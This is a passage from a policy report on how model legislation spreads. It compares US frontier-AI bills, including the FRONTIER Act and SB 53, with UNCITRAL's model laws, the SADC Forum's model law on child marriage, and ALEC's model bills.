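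The sponsors moved the rules on catastrophic risk into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Much of it comes from the states. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) matches SB 53 on the threshold of 10^26 operations, the three kinds of catastrophic risk, and the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion. The bill also uses California's terms "frontier AI framework" and "critical safety incident", and it requires annual independent audits, as Illinois does. This much overlap in a federal bill is strong evidence that the state laws have worked as a model law.

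The bill goes beyond the state laws in three ways:

- Federal officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not comply by writing a weak one.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a licensed organization to assess whether their precautions were adequate.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, which the secretary could renew after a new finding.

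These suspension orders would be a federal version of the kill switch that states abandoned after SB 1047. The bill would also make the orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

In exchange, the states would lose most of their authority over the subject. Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026) would prohibit states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, independent audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The June draft had a three-year limit, but this section has no expiry date.

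The clause arguably does not cover state laws already in force, because they do not impose a "new" obligation, although the sponsors evidently meant to include them. Whistleblower protection is not among the three areas, so California's and Illinois's rules on it might survive. States could also continue to regulate companies that use AI, protect children and control their own purchases of AI.

Khan warned that OpenAI's version of the same bargain would leave a period without effective rules if Congress displaced the state laws before federal officials had working evaluation methods and qualified assessors. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the most important rules, but qualified assessors might take much longer to become available.

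On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed replacing the clause with "floor preemption". States could keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, and the federal law would override weaker ones. She had not released the full text by the end of November. Floor preemption would remove the risk of a gap in enforcement and let states keep experimenting, but companies would lose the uniform rules they wanted. It is unclear who would decide which of two laws is more protective when, for example, one has stricter audits and the other a shorter reporting deadline.

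In the summer, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the bill in November and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They take control in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse, and could hold out for stronger safeguards than Trahan was able to negotiate with a Republican. Trump can still veto what they pass.

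### Similarity to rules abroad

CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, including SB 1047; the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice; commitments that 20 AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul; and Anthropic's proposal. Under all nine, developers are to adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models for dangerous capabilities and take steps to reduce the risks.

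The EU and state rules differ more in which models and harms they cover. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is one-tenth of California's, and the EU also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, which none of the state bills cover. A company that meets California's requirements may therefore have much more to do in Europe.

CSIS describes the development of American and European rules as "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and campaign groups worked on several texts at once. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led the EU working group on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write both California's expert report and the EU code. CSIS thinks the EU is unlikely to have exported its rules through the "Brussels effect". Both American and European drafters took the idea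 of a compute threshold from Biden's 2023 executive order.

The comparison may overstate how much the world agrees. CSIS chose texts that deal with severe risks from the most capable models, and Anthropic wrote its proposal to influence legislation, so some similarity is unsurprising. The comparison left out the model laws of the CIS Assembly, Parlatino and APHR, which do not contain these duties for frontier developers. CSIS notes the absence of voices from the Global South. The countries whose legislators wrote model laws through regional networks mostly took no part in the discussions that produced the frontier rules.

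### Legislators' coordination or companies' consent

The sponsors and their allies may have spread the rules by taking a successful text from one state to the next. Or the rules may have passed because they mostly required what companies already did.

There is good evidence that bill wording spread between states. Illinois legislators openly built on two earlier laws, and the final RAISE Act repeats California's thresholds. Michigan's unusual combination of $5 million and $100 million spending thresholds also appeared in an earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, and two legislative offices are unlikely to have chosen that pair of figures independently. The sponsors also issued a joint statement, and at least in California the same advocacy groups backed a bill from start to finish.

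But coordination does not explain why, as CSIS found across the states, the strictest proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and the same governor considered them a year apart. The governor vetoed SB 1047, which went well beyond companies' practice, and signed SB 53, in which legislators recorded that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice. New York's dropped audit requirement also fits the pattern.

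Existing practice was less uniform than this suggests. California's legislators also found that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient, so they made it mandatory. CSIS cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A law that makes the other companies do what the best ones do voluntarily has some value, and it also prevents the best ones from quietly stopping.

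Industry was also divided over SB 53. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. The association later asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

Illinois is the hardest case to explain if companies set the limits on state laws, because no other state had kept mandatory audits. OpenAI endorsed annual audits in June 2026, but only after the Illinois legislature had passed them. It may have wanted audits all along, or it may have accepted a rule it could no longer stop and hoped the same rule would apply everywhere. Either way, legislators could ask for more once companies had accepted the basic rules. Two states had already passed laws, two major developers were negotiating, and the audit requirement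 would not begin until 2028.

The provisions that survived probably did so because companies consented to them, and they look so similar from state to state because legislators and advocates were in contact. Legislators abroad could copy SB 53 without requiring developers to publish much more than they already do for California. The British bill to ban superintelligence and the Sanders–Casar bill lack this advantage because they would require companies to stop work in which they are investing heavily.

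## UNCITRAL's model laws: a comparison with wide uptake

The American states have spread one approach to frontier AI within a single country, while UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, has spread its rules for business around the world. Its two most widely used model laws, on commercial arbitration and electronic commerce, have each influenced legislation in about 90 countries, although UNCITRAL can't require any country to enact them. Most of the reasons for this success don't apply to frontier AI.

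### Governments as authors

Delegations from UNCITRAL's member states negotiate its texts in working groups, each with its own subject. Other organizations may attend as observers. For example, ICLRC, a Russian legal research centre, sent two experts to a session of the working group on electronic commerce.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting took six years to go through this procedure, according to UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the text. In 2018 the Czech government proposed that the secretariat monitor legal developments in AI and "smart contracts", which are programs that can carry out a contract automatically. The secretariat explored the subject and consulted experts, and the Commission referred the subject to the working group on electronic commerce in 2022. Over three sessions in 2022 and 2023, delegates took principles from UNCITRAL's earlier texts, added new ones, revised the set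 and asked the secretariat to redraft it as articles. Between sessions, the secretariat and the European Law Institute held an online event with people who design, run and use automated systems.

The Commission adopted the law by consensus in July 2024, meaning that delegations negotiated until no state formally objected, without a vote. That December, the UN General Assembly also adopted without a vote the resolution *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which recommends the text to all states.

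UNCITRAL publishes a guide to enactment with model laws like this one. The guide explains each article to the officials who will draft the national version and the judges who will apply it. It also shows where countries have a choice. Article 5, for instance, protects the validity of contracts that companies form using an automated system, and an optional clause in square brackets extends this protection to contracts they perform using one. A country that already has a law based on UNCITRAL's electronic commerce text can add the new articles to it.

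UNCITRAL's delegates act for governments, so a ministry that has helped negotiate a text can put it into a government bill. A delegate to the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament, by contrast, goes home with a text that no minister has helped write. But UNCITRAL's process is slow. The Czech government made its proposal before OpenAI released GPT-2.

### The current counts

The 1985 arbitration law is for companies that want private arbitrators instead of a court to settle an international dispute. It covers every stage, from the agreement to arbitrate to the enforcement of the arbitrators' decision. The 1996 electronic commerce law removes legal obstacles to replacing paper with electronic messages.

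| Model law | Adopted | Countries | Jurisdictions | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International commercial arbitration | 1985, amended 2006 | 93 | 127 | Current status page |
| Electronic commerce | 1996 | 88 | 171 | Current status page |
| Cross-border insolvency | 1997 | 60 | 63 | End of 2024 |
| Electronic signatures | 2001 | 40 | 42 | End of 2024 |
| Electronic transferable records | 2017 | 13 | 13 | Current status page |
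| Automated contracting | 2024 | None recorded | None recorded | End of 2025 |

The current figures come from UNCITRAL's status pages and the 2024 figures from a status note (UNCITRAL, 2025). There are two columns because provinces, states and territories often make their own commercial law. A country counts even if only part of it has enacted the text. China is on the arbitration list because of Hong Kong and Macao, and the United Kingdom because of Scotland, Bermuda and the British Virgin Islands.

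This counting rule matters most for electronic commerce. Of the 171 jurisdictions on UNCITRAL's list, 53 are American states and territories and 13 are Canadian provinces and territories. The states and provinces enacted uniform acts that expert bodies in each country had written in 1999 under the influence of the model law. More than a third of the total therefore comes from two federations that adopted the model law through a domestic text.

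UNCITRAL (2026) recorded only six new enactments across all its model laws in 2025: three of the law on transferable records, two of the insolvency law and one of the electronic commerce law.

### What "based on" means

UNCITRAL's status pages give no test for deciding whether a national law is based on a model. The secretariat updates each list when someone informs it of a change, and the General Assembly invites states to report their use of a text. UNCITRAL warns that the lists are "only indicative" and that readers should check each national law to see how far it departs from the model.

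In December 2020, UNCITRAL (2020) counted 84 countries with arbitration laws "based on" its model law. UNCITRAL's current page lists 93 with laws "based on or influenced by" it. Part of the increase comes from new statutes, such as Sierra Leone's in 2022, but the broader wording could also have added laws that would not have counted before.

The notes to the electronic commerce list give a better idea of how much countries changed the model. Twenty-two laws match it except in their provisions on certification and electronic signatures. UNCITRAL describes six laws, including Jordan's and Kuwait's, only as influenced by the model and its principles. Many others also contain rules from a second UNCITRAL text, the 2005 UN convention on electronic communications.

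UNCITRAL's records sometimes conflict with other sources and with each other. UNCITRAL lists Quebec as having enacted the Canadian uniform act, but *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, published in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, identifies Quebec as the only jurisdiction that took a different route. UNCITRAL's guide to the automated contracting law gives the number of states with the electronic commerce law as more than 90, but its status note for the end of the same year gives 87.

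Countries changed the arbitration text as well. Cuniberti reports in the encyclopedia entry *UNCITRAL Model Law* that a number of states dropped a clause that lets the parties to a domestic arbitration opt in to the international rules. For procurement and insolvency, UNCITRAL (2026) acknowledges that national laws incorporate the model to varying extents, depending on legal tradition and domestic policy.

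These lists are still much better evidence of uptake than the CIS Assembly has for its model laws, because they give the year of each country's law, which makes the statute much easier to find and compare with the model. But a count of 93 countries does not mean that all 93 have the same law.

### Why countries adopted them

Most available explanations for the wide uptake of UNCITRAL's model laws come from UNCITRAL and governments that adopted its texts. They show what these bodies expected to gain but do not measure how much extra trade or investment the laws produced.

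Countries have adopted UNCITRAL's model laws widely, mainly for commercial reasons. Companies that sign a cross-border contract often agree in advance where any arbitration will take place. In its explanatory note on the arbitration law, UNCITRAL (2006) argued that a party unsure about local law may refuse a place that would otherwise suit it. Foreign lawyers can easily recognize the model law, so a country that adopts it becomes acceptable to more companies. It may then attract arbitration business and reassure foreign investors.

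The list of adopters is consistent with this explanation. England, France, Switzerland and the state of New York, which are among the most popular places for international arbitration, are not on it. They had less to gain from a recognizable standard because foreign lawyers already knew their law. Singapore and Hong Kong, which built up their arbitration business later, are both on the list.

Governments have made similar arguments for the newer texts. Bahrain was the first country to enact the law on electronic transferable records, which lets digital files replace documents, such as bills of lading, that entitle the holder to goods. In Digital Boom, the Bahraini official Khalid Al Rumaihi said that the country's new legislation would change how people do business there and create a "sustainable trading environment".

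Governments also take little political risk in adopting these laws. An arbitration law applies mainly to companies that have chosen arbitration. An electronic commerce law lets people use electronic messages without forcing them to give up paper. Neither needs a large regulator, since ordinary courts can apply most of the rules, and no powerful industry stands to lose much. Governments can also change the text, which reduces the risk further. UNCITRAL (2006) gave this flexibility as its reason for choosing a model law.

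Small countries can get drafting help from UNCITRAL's secretariat. The secretariat worked with Kiribati's commerce ministry on the scope and content of a bill on electronic transactions, according to eTrade for all's *UNCITRAL*. Kiribati enacted UNCITRAL's texts on electronic commerce and transferable records in 2021. In Malaysia, the secretariat contributed to a working committee on the insolvency law enacted in 2025.

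Technical help alone may not lead a country to adopt a model law. In January 2025, a US government programme held a workshop on the model arbitration law for about 40 officials in Laos, with UNCITRAL's participation. Laos was still not on the list of states that had adopted the law in September 2026, although twenty months is a short time to pass a new law.

### The Model Law on Automated Contracting

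UNCITRAL's newest text on electronic commerce is its first model law written with AI in mind. It has ten articles and covers computer systems that can act without a person reviewing or intervening at each step. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because such a system made it, or because its terms are in computer code.

The most important rules for AI determine who is bound by what a system does. Suppose a retailer's AI purchasing agent orders 10,000 chairs instead of 100. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the order counts as the retailer's, even if it was unexpected, because the retailer was using the system to place orders. But the supplier may not rely on the order if the retailer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the retailer didn't expect it. A company also can't escape the consequences of breaking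 the law solely because an automated system did it.

These rules settle matters between buyer and seller. Other law governs any claims the retailer may have against the company that built the AI agent. Article 2 leaves rules on the design, operation or use of automated systems unaffected, so a country could enact both this text and a frontier AI law without a conflict. The drafters also aimed for technology neutrality, so a simple reordering program and an agent running on the most capable model available get the same treatment.

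This approach should help the text last, but it works only because the law deals with the legal effect of an action and not with how dangerous the system is. Drafters of a frontier AI law have to separate dangerous systems from ordinary ones.

UNCITRAL recorded no enactments of the automated contracting law in 2024 or 2025, and its September 2026 overview has no column for it. The low number is not surprising so soon after adoption. The law on transferable records was first enacted within about a year of its adoption, but after nine years only 13 countries have enacted it.

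Two other routes might bring the rules on automated contracting into use sooner. The Commonwealth, an association of mostly former British territories, published a model law on digital trade in 2025. According to the Cambridge International Law Journal, it covers automated contracting and aims to make the newer UNCITRAL texts easier for members to adopt. In UNCITRAL's *Work programme of the Commission* (2026), the secretariat suggested working with the European Law Institute on model contract terms, which companies could use without waiting for any legislature to act.

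The rest of UNCITRAL's work on AI concerns the use of AI in resolving disputes. The Commission's mandate is international trade law, and none of the future projects in its 2026 work programme deals with the safety of AI models.

### Private benefits and shared ones

A country that enacts the arbitration law can gain from it even if its neighbours do nothing. A frontier AI law mostly lacks this advantage, because it burdens the country's own developers and people who wait longer for new products, while everyone in the world benefits if it prevents a catastrophe.

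This gap can be large. Suppose a law costs a country C and reduces expected global harm by B, and a share s of the prevented harm would have fallen on that country. The world gains if B is greater than C, but the country gains only if s × B is greater than C. If s is 2%, the global benefit must be more than 50 times the country's cost for the country to gain.

The three variables differ between countries. The United States has a large s and could achieve a large B, because many leading developers are there, but its C is also large. A country without frontier developers may have a small C, but it can achieve little unless developers value its market enough to change how they build their models.

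Each country that adopts UNCITRAL's arbitration law makes it more familiar to lawyers abroad, and so more useful to the next country that considers it. But as more countries restrict frontier AI, a country without restrictions may become more attractive to developers who want to avoid them.

Rules that are cheap to meet are an important exception. As with the American state laws, a developer's costs rise little when another legislature passes the same disclosure rules. A pause or a ban would cost companies a great deal even if every country adopted the same text.

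Some benefits of a frontier AI law remain within the country that passes it. A government that receives incident reports may learn early about an AI system that can attack its banks or power grid. Officials who test models also gain expertise their agencies can use. These benefits could justify reporting and testing rules in a single country, but they are probably too small to justify stopping profitable research.

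### Other obstacles for frontier AI

Political resistance is harder to reduce. UNCITRAL's texts mostly give companies new options, while a frontier AI law restricts some of the world's richest companies. California's SB 1047 failed amid industry opposition, and only a much lighter successor became law.

Of UNCITRAL's methods, technical help would transfer best. An experienced team could help any parliament adapt a frontier AI text, and groups such as ControlAI already offer legislators drafting support. But drafting help would not supply the staff to evaluate models, whereas Kiribati's courts can decide whether an electronic contract is valid without such specialists.

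The flexibility that made UNCITRAL's texts easy to adopt could weaken a frontier AI law. Leaving out a clause on domestic arbitration has mostly local effects, but if a country doubles the compute threshold or exempts models that companies use internally, developers can move their riskiest work there and still endanger people in other countries.

Countries are also slow to update what they have enacted. UNCITRAL amended the arbitration law in 2006, but only about 50 of the 127 jurisdictions on its list have laws based on the amended text. The UN Information Service's *UNCITRAL advances dispute settlement and digital trade work at its 59th session* reports that the Commission adopted further revisions in July 2026, which national legislatures will now have to consider. Arbitration can still work under a 40-year-old text, but a compute threshold would need updating in less than 20 years.

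Legislators would find government authorship the hardest condition to reproduce. Governments could negotiate a frontier AI text themselves, as they do at UNCITRAL. But under a consensus rule, any country with leading developers could hold out for a weaker text, and President Trump has already rejected restrictions on superintelligence.

Drafters could try to create a private benefit like the one that made the arbitration law attractive. For example, adopting countries could recognize each other's audits, so that a developer with an approved audit in one would not have to repeat it in another. People in adopting countries might then get new models sooner than people in countries with separate rules. This would only work if the EU, the United States or another large market took part, since developers would have little reason to value recognition among small markets.

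## Model bills carried by legislators: southern Africa and ALEC

UNCITRAL's texts usually reach a parliament through a ministry that helped negotiate them. Two other long-running systems rely on legislators to bring models to their own legislatures. The Parliamentary Forum of the Southern African Development Community (SADC) writes model laws for 15 national parliaments, and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) writes model bills for state legislatures in the United States. Both have had models enacted into law. But the Forum's main success was on child marriage, where nearly all the southern African countries had already ratified a treaty that required them to legislate, and some of ALEC's bills benefit the companies that support it.

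### Why southern African legislators wrote a law on child marriage

SADC, a bloc of southern African states, approved the SADC Parliamentary Forum as one of its institutions in 1997, according to allAfrica's *Speaker Leads Multiparty Parliamentary Delegation to the 59th Plenary Assembly* (2026). The Forum's member parliaments together have more than 3,500 legislators, but the Forum cannot make law. It adopted a model law on HIV in 2008 and one on child marriage in 2016.

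In UNICEF figures from 2017, 48% of women in Mozambique and 42% in Malawi had married before 18, compared with 5% in Swaziland (now Eswatini), as Olaborede and Ndlovu (2021) report in *Real Law or Cover up*. Many governments in the region had set a minimum age but let younger people marry with the consent of parents or a court, or under customary or religious law. Girls Not Brides, an international campaign against child marriage, argues in *SADC Model Law* that these exceptions undermined the minimum age.

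The African Charter on the Rights and Welfare of the Child already prohibited child marriage and required states to take action, including legislation, to set the minimum age of marriage at 18. Of the 15 countries that Olaborede and Ndlovu list, only the Democratic Republic of the Congo had signed the charter without ratifying it. The model law therefore helped parliaments carry out a duty their countries had already accepted, so its uptake is not an example of legislation without a treaty.

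### From resolution to model law

In June 2014 the SADC Parliamentary Forum's plenary assembly unanimously approved a review of child marriage in the region. In February 2015 legislators and two partner organizations discussed what a model law might contain. Eva Velga Jhala, of a Zambian firm, drafted the law. Sweden and Norway funded the project, according to the Forum's *SADC Model Law on Eradicating Child Marriage* (2016). Its acknowledgments also include a Botswanan judge, traditional leaders and survivors of child marriage.

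The assembly considered a draft in November 2015 and sent it to civil society organizations and legal drafters for review. In March 2016, drafters from eight countries, who might later have to turn the model into a national bill, spent five days checking it in Johannesburg, according to the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA 2016). The SADC Parliamentary Forum (2016) reported that the legislators debated the text for nearly nine hours on 3 June 2016 and adopted it. In contrast, the minutes of the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament record no debate on its AI law.

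The model law has 46 sections. Under section 16, nobody below the minimum age can consent to marry, and any such marriage is void. Section 17 makes it a crime for anyone except a child to arrange, conduct or promote a child marriage or betrothal. Marriages that predate the law are voidable, so a court can dissolve them on request. Children born of a prohibited marriage remain legitimate, and the parties keep any citizenship they gained through it. Other sections provide for restraining orders, safety homes, enforcement officers and a fund.

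The Forum made the text easy to copy. It left fines and prison terms as "XXX", with a note to follow national sentencing policy. Explanatory notes describe how to adapt each part and warn drafters to check for conflicts with laws on subjects such as adoption, citizenship and trafficking. They also advise legislators to work closely with the executive, even though most of the region's parliaments let individual members introduce bills.

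### What national parliaments enacted

The table draws mainly on the SADC Parliamentary Forum's 2024 stocktaking, *Report of the Regional Parliamentary Model Laws Oversight Committee*, and on Olaborede and Ndlovu. The details for Zambia also draw on Himonga (2025), in *The End of Child Marriages in Zambia?*, and those for Zimbabwe and Tanzania on the women's rights organization Equality Now (2023).

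| Country | Earlier exception or gap | What changed | Link to the model law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | Marriage at 16 with parental consent | Parliament unanimously passed a law against "premature unions" in July 2019 and reformed family law | The committee reports that the 2019 law took most of the model's provisions |
| Zimbabwe | Girls could marry at 16 | Constitutional Court ended this in January 2016; 2022 act bans all marriage under 18, with up to five years in prison | The court ruled before the Forum adopted the model |
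| Zambia | No uniform age of 18 | Acts of 2022, 2023 and 2024 set the age at 18, including for customary marriage, and make underage marriages void | Same main rule; copying unclear |
| Malawi | Constitution allowed marriage at 15 with parental consent | Constitutional amendment in 2017 | Law Commission used the model in a 2024 review of national law |
| South Africa | Marriage under 18 with consent | Marriage Bill still before Parliament in November 2026 | Pending |
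| Tanzania | Girls could marry at 15, or at 14 with a court's approval | Courts ruled against these provisions in 2016 and 2019; government had not amended the act by October 2023 | None evident |
| Angola | Girls could marry at 15 and boys at 16 with a guardian's consent | No reform apparent in 2024 | None evident |

Mozambique is the strongest case, because the committee says the law was inspired by the model and adopted most of its provisions. The CIS Assembly could not show as much for Kazakhstan's AI law. However, the claim comes from the Forum's own committee, and a section-by-section comparison of Mozambique's law with the model would be better evidence.

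The connection is weaker elsewhere. Zambia's rule that an underage marriage is void matches section 16, but the UN convention on discrimination against women already required states to give child marriages no legal effect. In Zimbabwe, the 2013 constitution and the court ruling made a new statute likely regardless of what the Forum did. A presenter told the committee that in some countries reform had been ad hoc and there was too little data to show how the changes came about.

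Parliaments may also find it easier to copy the ban than the services around it. Malawi's Law Commission found few prosecutions, a lack of protective measures and nothing in national law to reduce the harm to children already married. It recommended a separate act on child marriage.

### How the Forum follows up

Olaborede and Ndlovu praised the model law for allowing no exceptions to the minimum age and for protecting children already in marriages. They thought its main weaknesses were that it bound nobody, that countries had not enacted it, and that few people in the region knew about it. They wrote before the Zimbabwean and Zambian acts, but in June 2025 a South African legislator, Ntombovuyo Mente, still moved a motion calling implementation "slow and inconsistent". The SADC Parliamentary Forum's *Motion on Slow Implementation of the SADC Model Law* (2025) would have parliaments urge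 their governments to act, an acknowledgement that legislators could not do everything themselves.

The Forum has a standing committee to monitor model laws, which the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament and ASEAN Parliamentarians for Human Rights do not appear to have. But the committee struggles to get information. In 2024 it described parliaments' replies as poor and asked each parliament for a permanent contact person. The Forum commissioned five surveys on uptake, but only two produced results in time for the committee's next annual review, SADC Parliamentary Forum's *Report of the SADC PF Regional Parliamentary Model Laws Oversight Committee* (2025). The Forum planned to launch an online dashboard in November 2026 to track the child marriage law it had adopted ten years earlier.

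At the same meeting, Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, said that without a binding parliament, model laws "depend on whether each country feels like domesticating them". allAfrica's *Mudenda Leads Final Push to Turn SADC Forum Into a Real Parliament* describes a campaign by six speakers to give the Forum legislative powers. Member governments would have to agree, and the Forum's texts would then no longer be model laws.

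### Other model laws, and one on AI

The Forum has also written model laws on elections, public finance and gender-based violence. The committee commended Lesotho, Zambia and Zimbabwe for their work on the 2018 elections law. In August 2025 Angola amended three electoral laws that one of its legislators described as aligned with the model, according to allAfrica's *Luanda Hosts SADC'S Meeting On Legislative Harmonization*. The model public finance law caps public debt at 50–60% of GDP. Researchers for a debt-policy network compared it with national laws in Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe and found weak penalties for mismanagement in all three countries.

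It is unclear how far the Forum has got with a model law on AI. Its plenary in Victoria Falls in June 2025 focused on AI, but mainly on parliaments' own use of it. Nyeve, in *Sadc PF finalises Model Law on AI*, reported that the Forum was finalising the text, and ZBC News' *SADC PF Symposium urges region to embrace AI with responsible regulation* mentioned a "Draft Model Law". But Kurewa, in *SADC PF plenary session ends with AI, cyber-security resolutions*, also for ZBC News, reported that the Forum had recommended developing such a law, which suggests an earlier stage. A symposium on AI held by the National Assembly of Seychelles (2025) concluded that the Forum needed to finish the model.

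The Forum's internal papers suggest slow progress on AI. In late 2024 its committee listed four new subjects that the plenary had approved in principle: prisons, mining, strategic assets, and constitutionalism. AI was not among them. A year later, the SADC Parliamentary Forum's *President's Report to the Executive Committee* (2025) had a chapter on the prison law but none on an AI law. The Forum does not appear to have published an AI draft since. SADC itself is preparing a regional model policy and regulatory framework on AI, according to SARDC's *Harnessing AI to strengthen SADC parliamentary effectiveness*, so officials may produce a common text before the legislators do.

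### ALEC's task forces and its AI bills

ALEC brings American state legislators and companies together in task forces, each with its own subject. The task force that covers AI has nearly 200 members, including legislators, companies and policy experts, according to ALEC's *Communications and Technology*. Its members develop and vet model bills, which legislators who belong to ALEC can then introduce in their own states.

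Company representatives can have a leading role in ALEC. Mark Behrens, a lawyer whose firm defends companies in civil cases, co-chaired ALEC's civil justice task force and was also a paid consultant to an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce. ALEC's marketing chief, Bill Meierling, said that companies join to get feedback from legislators and that ALEC has checks on corporate influence.

ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026) contains seven model policies and a review of AI legislation from 2023 to 2025. ALEC's general AI bill, the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, opens with a legislative finding that AI is "the next great tool for human flourishing" (ALEC, *Communications and Technology / Model Policies*). ALEC's Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act would stop states from adopting taxes that unfairly disadvantage AI, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing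 Bias*. ALEC has also written a bill on AI in clinical services and a resolution on AI in criminal justice.

The toolkit warns that licensing or risk tiers could keep new companies out of the market and slow software development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit*. ALEC prefers a "light-touch" approach. Americans for Prosperity, an allied campaign group, promotes legislation in its *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) that would treat computing as protected speech and affirm that AI should not face special regulation. It cites Idaho's Senate Bill 1067 as an example.

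ALEC is therefore using the model-bill method mostly to limit AI regulation. A state that enacted a rule against special regulation of AI would find it harder to justify a frontier AI law like California's, although its legislature could still pass one as an exception. ALEC says many states have enacted or proposed AI bills similar to its own, though similarity alone is weak evidence that they copied ALEC.

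### The 2019 investigation of copied bills

The best-known count of copied bills in the United States dates from 2019. Reporters at USA Today and The Arizona Republic spent two years on it with the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom. The team collected nearly one million bills from all 50 states and Congress, covering eight years, and used an algorithm to compare their wording with that of known model bills.

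The reporters found at least 10,000 bills that legislators had copied almost entirely from a model, about 1% of all the bills. More than 2,100 of these copies, about a fifth, became law. Without the pass rate for other bills in the same legislatures, this doesn't show whether copying helped bills pass. More than 4,000 copies benefited industry. Others had broader support, such as those that made it easier for members of the military to vote.

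Legislators introduced ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act in at least 32 states from 2012, and 12 states enacted it. The bill requires people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, to seek money from a compensation trust before they can sue a company. The process can take up to a year, and many patients die within a year of diagnosis. Behrens testified for the bill in at least 13 states, and in several of them nobody told legislators that he belonged to the organization that had written it. He argued that the bill changed only the timing of claims and placed no new burden on the people filing them.

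The reporters also interviewed more than 50 sponsors. Half knew that they had sponsored a model bill, but 20 either did not know where their bill came from or claimed to have written at least part of it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, learned that he had put his name to 72 copied bills, 13 of which had become law. He was the main sponsor of only one of the 72. Members of his chamber sign on to bills based on short memos that need not include the bill's text or name its author.

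The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona think tank, used state bills to influence Congress. Its "Right to Try" model bill, on access to experimental drugs, passed in 41 states before Congress enacted a version in 2018. The institute's chief executive, Victor Riches, said this was the plan from the start. The sponsors of the state frontier AI laws have taken a similar route, but the federal FRONTIER Act would displace most of their work.

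### Which legislators copy

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist then at Columbia University, studied ALEC's influence and found that less experienced legislators are more likely to use copied bills. He told the reporters that new members may know they are conservative and pro-business but not what legislation would follow from that, and that ALEC supplies that legislation.

He did not think the bills were enough by themselves. ALEC approaches legislators when they are first elected and meets them at events every year, so the legislators get to know the people behind the bills. He thought progressive groups had failed to match ALEC because they hadn't invested in such relationships. This could help explain why ASEAN Parliamentarians for Human Rights does not appear to have found a sponsor for its AI law, and why ControlAI, which drafted the British superintelligence bill, spent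 more than a year briefing legislators first.

### What text matching can and cannot show

Text matching is good at finding near-verbatim copies in a large set of bills. It doesn't rely on sponsors, many of whom don't know or won't say where a bill came from. It can also reveal unknown model bills. In a separate analysis, the Center for Public Integrity searched for identical phrases in different states, found tens of thousands of bills, and then traced the origins of the language in dozens of them.

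The method misses legislators who adopt an idea in their own words, so 10,000 is a minimum. This would matter more in southern Africa, where the Forum tells drafters to adapt its text to national style. Mozambique legislates in Portuguese, so an English text search would miss even the Forum's strongest case unless someone translated the law first.

A match between two bills does not always show who copied whom, since both may draw on a third source, as several Latin American AI texts do. A sponsor who copies a model bill may already have wanted the same law, in which case the model saved time without changing the result.

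Counts of enacted copies can also understate or overstate a model bill's effect. A Wisconsin campus speech bill that closely followed Goldwater's model did not pass the legislature, but the state's universities adopted some of its ideas as rules. Arizona enacted a Goldwater bill that lets people sue over occupational licensing rules, but by 2019 Riches knew of nobody who had used it.

### Who drafts, who pays and who gains

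Few legislators have the time or staff to write a long bill from scratch. The Forum's text gave each parliament 46 sections, a list of the relevant treaties and notes for its drafters. ALEC offers American legislators a similar service. Allison Anderman, a lawyer at a gun-control organization that opposes much of what conservative groups promote, defended the general practice, telling the reporters that "this is how all laws are written". Pennsylvania's nonpartisan drafting office often copies from models too.

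The Forum depends on foreign donors to pay for this help, and work on its four new subjects was slow in 2024 because money was short. Donors can therefore influence which laws the Forum writes, and the project that produced the child marriage law also promotes the sexual and reproductive health services that appear throughout the law. But Sweden and Norway had no commercial interest in that law, unlike the companies and insurers that stood to save money from the asbestos bill.

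Lisa Graves, of the research group Documented, said the 2019 findings showed how much of the democratic process legislators had "outsourced to special interests". Her point is strongest where the public cannot see who wrote a bill. Groups that supply model bills need not register as lobbyists or sign in at hearings, and titles such as "Asbestos Transparency Act" can hide what a bill does. Meierling replied that voters can remove legislators who fail to represent them. That safeguard is weak if neither voters nor sponsors know where the text came from.

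The argument about staff shortages is stronger, but it supports only help that legislators can check. The Forum names its drafter and donors at the front of its model law and explains each part. States could bring similar openness to ALEC bills by requiring sponsors to disclose the source. Disclosure would matter even more for frontier AI, because much of the expertise on the most capable models is inside the companies that a law would regulate. A small parliament could not easily tell whether a company had written its suggested definition of a dangerous model to exclude its own products.

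## What a legislature can do without its government or a treaty

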